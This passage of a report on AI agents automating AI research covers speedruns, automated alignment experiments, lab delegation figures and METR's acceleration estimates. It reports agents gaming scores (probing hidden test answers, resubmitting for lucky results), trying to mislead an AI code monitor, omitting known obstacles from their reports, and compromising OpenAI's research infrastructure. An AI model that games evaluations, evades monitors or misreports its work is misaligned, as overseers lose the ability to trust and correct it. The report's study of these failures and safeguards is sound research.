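The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to merge, though these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speed-up. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. In an earlier analysis from April, METR (2026) found four speedrun records credited partly to AI agents, all using fairly shallow ideas. Many recent human records used ideas that were no deeper, so four cases can't show that agents are worse at finding deep ideas. One of the agents found that the compiled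 code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

### Agents as alignment researchers

Speeding up a program is a narrow engineering task. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on a more open research question: how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. People may face the same problem when they supervise systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as follows:

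performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

The last score is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. A result of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means weak supervision worked as well as correct answers. The models were small ones from the Qwen family, and their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

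Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, proposing their own methods and designing their own experiments. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, and they shared findings and code. They recovered 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

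The comparison somewhat favours the agents because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. In effect, they tuned their methods on the test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Performance on new tasks is a fairer measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where it still did twice as well as the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

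The gain didn't carry over to a production model. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, not 97%. The method relies on the strong model's preferences to correct the weak supervisor's mistakes, and those preferences were too weak to help on production data. The researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting those preferences, so the result is weak evidence that such methods can't work at scale.

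In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised ways to retrain a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The score was a geometric mean across three to five safety benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten problems, the leading method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

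They also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise an idea, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own. In the earlier experiment, vague and varied directions had helped considerably. These results suggest that people can help by broadening the search, but not necessarily by telling agents what to try first.

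### What a good score makes possible

All these loops can run without people because a program can judge each attempt. Judging must take little time and compute, since most attempts fail. It must also be reliable, because a loop that keeps the highest-scoring of many attempts will also keep those that scored well by luck.

GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in METR's study. If none of them were actually faster and each timing had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best variant would still look about 0.9% faster, almost as much as GPT-5.5's real gain. Averaging 40 timings of each variant would cut this false gain to about 0.15%, but it would take 40 times as much computing. That is practical when a training run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that testing a change to a frontier model's pretraining may cost millions of dollars in computing, so nobody could test hundreds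 of variants this way.

A score can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. Some of METR's agents saved time by stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target, which the maintainer rejected as brittle. In the weak-to-strong experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the supervisor. Agents also worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

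Gaming breaks the loop because it raises the score without passing anything useful to the next system, so the false gain has a closure of zero. It can also waste later turns, since an unattended loop will start its next attempts from the false improvement. Sakana AI reports that its own systems have produced self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment.

Better safeguards help limit cheating. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study never saw the test questions, and a separate AI monitor read their code before each training run. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, and in 8 it tried to mislead the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem. The true rate could be higher, since the check may have missed some cheating. Chen and colleagues also warn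 that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Other designs prevent agents from editing their own scores. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) keeps scoring outside the agents' control, and *Athanor* (2026), which applies the autoresearch loop to post-training, runs training and evaluation as independent services. A high score still may not mean a better model, so Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in this kind of research to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations.

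### Why the loops don't join up

A company could run hundreds of these loops without closing the development cycle, because each loop's results must reach the system that runs the next one. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel met this condition when Google used it to train Gemini. A better scaffold for a frozen model doesn't meet it unless the laboratory uses the improved agent for its research. A better training recipe for a tiny model doesn't meet it until somebody shows that the recipe works on a large one.

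Improvements can also interfere with one another. If ten loops each find a useful change, there are 1,024 possible combinations. One chip running five-minute experiments could test them all in under four days. At frontier scale, even a few full tests would be very expensive, so people have to judge which changes to combine.

The largest obstacle is that there is no quick way to score the cycle as a whole. The cycle succeeds if the next model does better research, but a laboratory can find that out only by training the model and using it for a while. The small loops rely on substitute measures that take minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues see a safety risk in this, because some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities that are easier to test.

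Chen and colleagues also ran the published experiment that comes closest to connecting a small loop to frontier development. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which contained only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

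One frontier model did much of a specific job in training its successor. But it could change only the training data, and the final score came from the same kind of audit it had optimised against. People chose the ten problems and the audit, and the model Anthropic released went through the company's full alignment training instead.

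## What frontier laboratories delegate and what people still decide

In most work at frontier laboratories, a researcher gives an agent part of a project, looks at what comes back and decides what to do next, rather than leaving the agent to run in an unattended loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. For now, how much people do varies a lot between stages of the development cycle.

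### Choosing directions and ideas

At OpenAI, people still choose the research priorities and pick the ideas and results worth following up. They also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company sorted its coding agents' output using an Epoch AI taxonomy that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents produced more of every kind of output in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

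The breakdown is weaker evidence than it seems, because decisions take few words. If an agent writes 10,000 lines of code and one sentence recommending that the team drop a project, almost none of its output is planning, but the sentence may matter more than the code. The breakdown shows that researchers rarely ask agents for long plans, but not how often they take an agent's advice.

A more direct approach is to test whether AI can tell a good research proposal from a bad one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner. The paper keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. A model's score is the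 percentage of these pairs on which it prefers the same proposal as the researchers.

On a test with 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77%. Each model's result has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5's score may be no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general agentic tests. Models' ability to judge proposals doesn't seem to be improving as fast as their other abilities, though a test this small could easily miss a moderate improvement.

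The human judgments used as the standard are also not very reliable. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they talked to each other. Discussion and the confidence filter raised that to 68%, and keeping only large differences in score raised it to 77%. The test therefore covers unusually clear cases, and experts would agree much less about a typical pair. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 had used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Both sets of judgments may therefore have been hasty.

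The models may also do worse partly because, when two proposals answer the same research question, they seem to give too much weight to how well each one answers it. On the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Better instructions might therefore close some of the gap without improving the underlying model.

*TastyBench*, an early-stage project, used a different standard, the speed at which a paper collects citations. Frontier models were quite bad at predicting this from summaries. The researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of research taste, so the result is only weak additional evidence against the models.

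Poor judgement about which proposals to pursue wastes the experiments that follow. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that agents that can't reliably screen proposals may scale up flawed methods. They built a test of this skill from 1,099 real proposals because existing tests rarely cover it. Bad screening does the most harm when each trial is a large training run, so human selection is hardest to replace there.

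### Writing and reviewing code

Delegation has gone furthest in coding. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines merged to production and may slightly understate Claude's share, because some of the remaining lines are auto-generated.

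OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also put AI's share of his company's code at about 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). He added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing, which suggests the figure is more an impression than a measurement.

The share of lines that Claude wrote does not show who decided what the code should do. Code counts as Claude's whether an engineer described every function in detail or gave the agent one sentence and accepted the result. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review the work. Merged code per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024, but that figure does not show who made the decisions either, and the company says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

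Some of the extra code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors 1,000-fold in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably not have given anyone that job, so the estimate isn't a measure of labour saved, but the example shows that one person can now supervise a project that would once have been too tedious to start.

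Code also has to be clear enough for someone else to build on. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is roughly as good now, though they don't all agree. Claude's automated reviews catch some bugs that people miss, but human review is still a bottleneck. So writing code is much closer to full autonomy than reviewing it.

### Running experiments and fixing what breaks

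Claude has also become much better at problems where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computer cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

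Another Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections, which is fairly strict. But the judge may make the same mistakes as the agent, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month. If engineers learn which problems Claude handles well and bring it more of those, the success rate will rise even if Claude doesn't improve. That probably doesn't explain all of a 50-point rise in six months.

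A 76% success rate still leaves plenty of work for people on a long project. If a project needs five sessions of this difficulty and their outcomes are independent, all five will succeed without correction only about 25% of the time.

OpenAI also found that its agents needed help. Their success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across several levels of difficulty, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Many of OpenAI's successes would not count under Anthropic's rule, so comparing the two companies' rates makes little sense.

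OpenAI also has some evidence that doesn't depend on an AI judge. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. More reliable infrastructure could also explain these declines, but OpenAI's staff report that agents are especially good at this kind of troubleshooting.

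The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents.

OpenAI's internal tests give some idea of which research tasks suit its models. In *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol scores 68% on debugging research systems, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5, and 61% on writing kernels, compared with 29%. But on a test based on nanoGPT, Sol scores under 10%, while the lower-cost GPT-5.6 Terra scores 14.5%. OpenAI doesn't explain these scales in detail, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing models. They suggest large gains in debugging and low-level optimisation, but less consistent results in improving a whole training program.

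### Choosing the next step

During an investigation, a researcher keeps deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude on these smaller decisions using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, the company found a point where the researcher's choice sent the work off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only what had happened before that choice and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the AI's next step or the researcher's was better.

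Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. At that sample size, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so the result doesn't mean that Claude makes better decisions than researchers. Suppose a person and a model each choose well 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The model will then choose better in 80% of the cases where the person chose badly, even though the two are equally skilled.

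Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge doesn't simply favour other Claude models. If Claude wins 64% of the time when the researcher is going astray and 20% of the time otherwise, it would win half of all decisions only if researchers were going astray in more than roughly two-thirds of them. Anthropic's researchers presumably go astray less often than that, so on average their own choices are still better.

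This calculation is crude because the two sets are extremes and most decisions probably fall between them. The judge also had a record of where the researcher's choice led, but had to estimate where Claude's suggestion would have led.

Still, 64% is high enough for Claude to be useful as a second opinion. A researcher who always followed its advice would abandon many good decisions, but one who could recognise the good suggestions would avoid some detours. Judging which suggestions to follow is the skill that remains valuable, and the test doesn't measure whether Claude has it.

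### Training, testing and releasing the model

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* described the model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI said the team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. Codex tracked patterns during the training run, proposed fixes and built tools that helped researchers see how the new model's behaviour differed from earlier models'. Engineers used it to improve the software around the model, and during the launch it adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell.

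GPT-5.3-Codex also helped with some of the analysis. One researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was getting done each time it responded to a user. To answer this question, it devised simple measures of how often it asked for clarification, how users reacted and how far each task had advanced. It then applied them to all the session logs and wrote a report.

Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) calls it an overstatement to say, as some headlines did, that the model built itself, because other software companies also use AI to manage deployments, debug and handle test results. That correction is fair, but early versions of the model did help to improve later ones, which is a feedback loop. OpenAI's examples don't include Codex choosing the main training method or deciding that the model was ready.

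In a later case, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained the smaller Luna model from a fairly underspecified prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. This was a much larger assignment than debugging a run, and Sol had to settle many details itself because the prompt was vague. But a person still chose the assignment, and working on a smaller model is easier than producing a stronger successor.

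In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach that threshold, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not. The rating measures a model's capability, so it doesn't show how many decisions OpenAI has delegated.

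The same system card gives a reason to keep people involved. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. If an agent can't find one of the datasets for an experiment, runs the experiment without it and reports only the final score, a researcher may draw the wrong conclusion and will find the problem only by checking the underlying work. Delegation saves less time if people can't rely on the agent's summary.

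The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. His evidence is his own impressions and a selection of users' reactions.

People also still decide when to stop a line of work. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it placed further restrictions on its Astra model in August, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59% the following week. But researchers used many of those chips for training and experiments on other models,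 which offset about 85% of the fall.

### How much work the agents do

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Willison describes a chart in which the median was close to zero through February, reached about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, and then climbed steeply from late July. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

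By then, the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday. This doesn't mean that agents did three times as much research as people, because an agent may finish a day's coding in an hour or spend all night pursuing a mistake. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July. Since a share can't exceed 100%, the agents must have started with less than 1%. Their share in July could have been 5% or 50%, which would have very different effects on the loop. The number of tokens that agents used grew about 22-fold. OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress.

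The spending data allow a rough check on the earlier estimate of the loop gain, which depended partly on the share of a laboratory's research budget spent on running AI researchers. A tenth of researchers use more than $7,000 of AI a day and another 40% use more than $600, so the average is at least $940. If the true average is $2,000 and the organisation has 2,000 people, a headcount chosen only for illustration, they would use $1 billion of AI over 250 working days. That is 2% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute in 2026.

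The share of research spending would be higher than 2%, since part of the $50 billion pays for serving customers, but running the agents costs OpenAI less than it charges customers, which would lower it. That method gives a loop gain above one only if the share passes about half, and from these figures, OpenAI appears to have been well short of that in August. But median use had quadrupled since June, so the estimate could soon be out of date.

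Some adoption figures are much less informative. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex produces 99.8% of the company's weekly output tokens. This figure counts only text generated by AI, so it doesn't measure how much of the company's work AI does. Agents also write far more text than chatbots as they work, so the percentage would be high even if agents handled only a few kinds of task.

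### What researchers expected

The 2026 data roughly match what many researchers predicted. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a gradual path from programming assistants to systems that do research on their own. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

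Two participants thought validation was the difficulty, because AI can easily produce many ideas but has trouble separating the good ones from the bad. Another argued that a model crosses an important threshold when it can evaluate and rank its own answers, after which human time stops being a major constraint. On this view, AI could take over choosing ideas without becoming especially creative, if it became a good judge of them.

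A doctoral student was more sceptical, arguing that nobody can tell beforehand which idea will change a field. If so, a model can't easily learn to pick out such ideas from human ratings, because the raters can't pick them out either. This objection applies more strongly to automating rare breakthroughs than to automating the incremental work that takes up most of a laboratory's time.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong and that they see progress before outsiders do. Sceptics replied that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. All these explanations are plausible, and the interviews can't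 show which matters most.

The sample isn't representative either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, recruited some through their own networks, and used Claude to help classify the answers. The interviews are more useful for the arguments they record than for the exact numbers on each side. They also predate nearly all of the company data from 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds.

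### Which stages still need people

The table gives a rough rating of AI's autonomy at each stage in late 2026. A stage can rank low even if AI makes the people working on it much faster.

| Stage | What AI does | What people do | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting direction | Little long-range planning, some advice | Set priorities and divide up computing power | Low |
| Selecting ideas | Produces many proposals but ranks them poorly | Choose which ones to test | Low |
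| Writing code | Writes most of it | Specify the goal | High |
| Reviewing code | Catches some of the bugs that people miss | Review changes and remain a bottleneck | Medium |
| Running and debugging experiments | Handles much of the work, including some open-ended problems | Step in on many of the longer tasks | Medium to high |
| Interpreting results | Analyses data and suggests next steps | Decide what to believe and what to try next | Low to medium |
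| Training and release | Monitors runs, fixes faults and helps with tests | Approve, pause and release | Low |

Laboratories can check the highly rated tasks in the table more easily than the low-rated ones. An engineer can see whether code runs and confirm that a crash has stopped. It may take months to learn whether a choice of direction was right, and the laboratory rarely finds out where a different choice would have led. The low ratings could therefore partly reflect caution as well as weak models, because a company has little basis for trusting an AI with decisions that are hard to check.

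Almost all the evidence on daily work comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents whose usefulness they are measuring. Outsiders can't inspect the codebases or session logs. Both companies benefit from showing that their staff rely heavily on AI, but they also have a reason to emphasise that people remain in control. The most believable results are those unfavourable to the models, such as the 20% win rate against strong human decisions and OpenAI's figure for interventions. Anthropic also helped produce *TASTE*, on which its own best model did poorly.

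Two companies can't represent the whole industry either. Google's AlphaEvolve results cover particular optimisation projects, not how its researchers divide their ordinary work with AI. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that the country's AI companies were "very application oriented" and didn't think much about an intelligence explosion, but one person's view from 2025 doesn't establish how much those companies delegate.

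Even Anthropic and OpenAI publish their most detailed figures on the stages of research that are easiest to count. Neither reports how often its researchers adopt a direction an agent proposed, or how those projects turn out compared with the ones people chose. Readers could learn more about the remaining human role from those two figures than from another increase in the share of code AI writes.

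## Measured acceleration in researchers' work and in model progress

Company figures on delegation show how much work researchers hand to agents, but not how much this speeds up the research. That speedup can be measured more directly by comparing how much people get done with and without AI, or by tracking how fast the models improve. In October 2026, the first method gave a figure of about 12 at Anthropic and the second gave about 2, largely because they measure different things.

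### A trial that better tools made harder to run

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The result is now mostly of historical interest, because coding agents spread widely only later that year.

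METR (2026) reported in February on a follow-up trial that began in August 2025. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| The 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.2× |
| The 47 new ones | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

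Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the effect. The trial requires developers to do some tasks without AI, and a growing share were unwilling to do so for the $50 an hour METR offered, down from $150 in the first study. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

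This kind of selection can hide most of the effect. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 80% on the other half. If the developer submits only the first half, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%, even though the average across all the tasks is over 40%. METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably lower bounds, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Some developers also worked on other things while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

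### Fourfold in March, twelvefold in October

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal, since nobody has to give up AI to answer one. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said the same tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. Three differently worded questions about how much more useful work they produced with AI gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

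The speed-up from AI differs from the gain in value because people take on extra tasks when AI makes them easy. Suppose a researcher spends one day analysing data and a second day using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken five days by hand. The two days' work would have taken six days without AI, a threefold speed-up. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the dashboard and spent both days on analysis. If the dashboard is as useful as a day and a half of analysis, the two days' work is only 1.25 times as valuable as it would have been without AI.

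Staff gave higher figures in Anthropic's own polls. The fourfold uplift in the earlier calibration was the median answer in a March 2026 Slack poll of 130 staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff were saying the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. These later polls were informal votes by emoji reaction, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

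Part of the rise could come from comparing a median with an average. If nine people answer 4 and one answers 84, the median is 4 and the average is 12. The models improved a great deal between March and October, so some of the rise is probably real, but the two polls can't show how much.

People are also bad at judging how they would have done without AI. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's time savings by an average of 40 percentage points. They thought their work took about a fifth less time with AI, when it took about a fifth more. Seven survey respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both were overstating the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR leans towards thinking their estimates are closer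 to the truth.

The survey samples are another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, so a single answer could noticeably change the results. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the survey summary had counted one missing answer as negative.

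Even if researchers reported their own speed accurately, their answers would not give the laboratory's rate of progress. Brinsa points out that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on a laboratory as a whole is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic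 supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes this as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly", but METR's narrower finding concerns how fast the models' abilities rise, not how often new models appear.

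The public part of the case depends mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. It then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |
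| Main AECI analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the AECI | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

The interval around 1.9 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Suppose one model raises a benchmark score from 60% to 80%, and the next raises it to 90%. Whether the second step is smaller depends on how much harder the remaining questions are, which the percentages don't show. Changing this assumption produced most of the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

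METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The main analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure would be misleading.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher said that AI lets people try far more ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because they took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

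METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". If AI did cause most of the acceleration, it did so mainly by helping people.

Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. But an outsider would need the estimates of algorithmic progress, among other figures, to calculate the loop gain.

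METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report with METR. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Using figures from that report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The agreement between the two estimates is only modest support, since both came from one company's internal data.

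### Other explanations for the faster pace

More training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, could account for the acceleration only if compute had started growing faster. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, and growth at the same rate would have kept the AECI rising at the same rate. METR is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. Similarly, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that the number of capability researchers is growing 1.5- to 2-fold a year, but this would steepen the trend only if the number used to grow more slowly.

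The possibility that a single outlying model explains the measured acceleration is harder to dismiss. Claude Mythos Preview, from a new and larger family of models, scored far above its predecessors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Adding the latest of those models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

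The pseudonymous forum writer dprkay replotted METR's chart in several ways with Claude's help. A version with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper trend afterwards also matched the data well, and its later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay also points out that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same underlying model. If so, they add less evidence than two separate models would. These are exploratory fits to a handful of noisy points, but they show that an outlier could plausibly account for a third of the apparent acceleration.

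A more serious challenge is that Anthropic's acceleration may be a benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. In a post written after METR's assessment, part of *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores accelerated only in late 2025, also roughly twofold. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier change, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

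This would explain why each company seems to have sped up only once. It could also help explain the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since OpenAI's speed-up falls inside METR's baseline period. (The timing of such breaks is itself uncertain. An earlier essay, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the doubling of ECI progress in early 2024.)

METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. The disagreement is about what kept the pace high in 2026. If a new training method permanently steepened the trend, AI assistance might have added little. METR thinks AI had become the main cause by October, but its reasons are redacted. Public data don't settle this, so the 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration itself.

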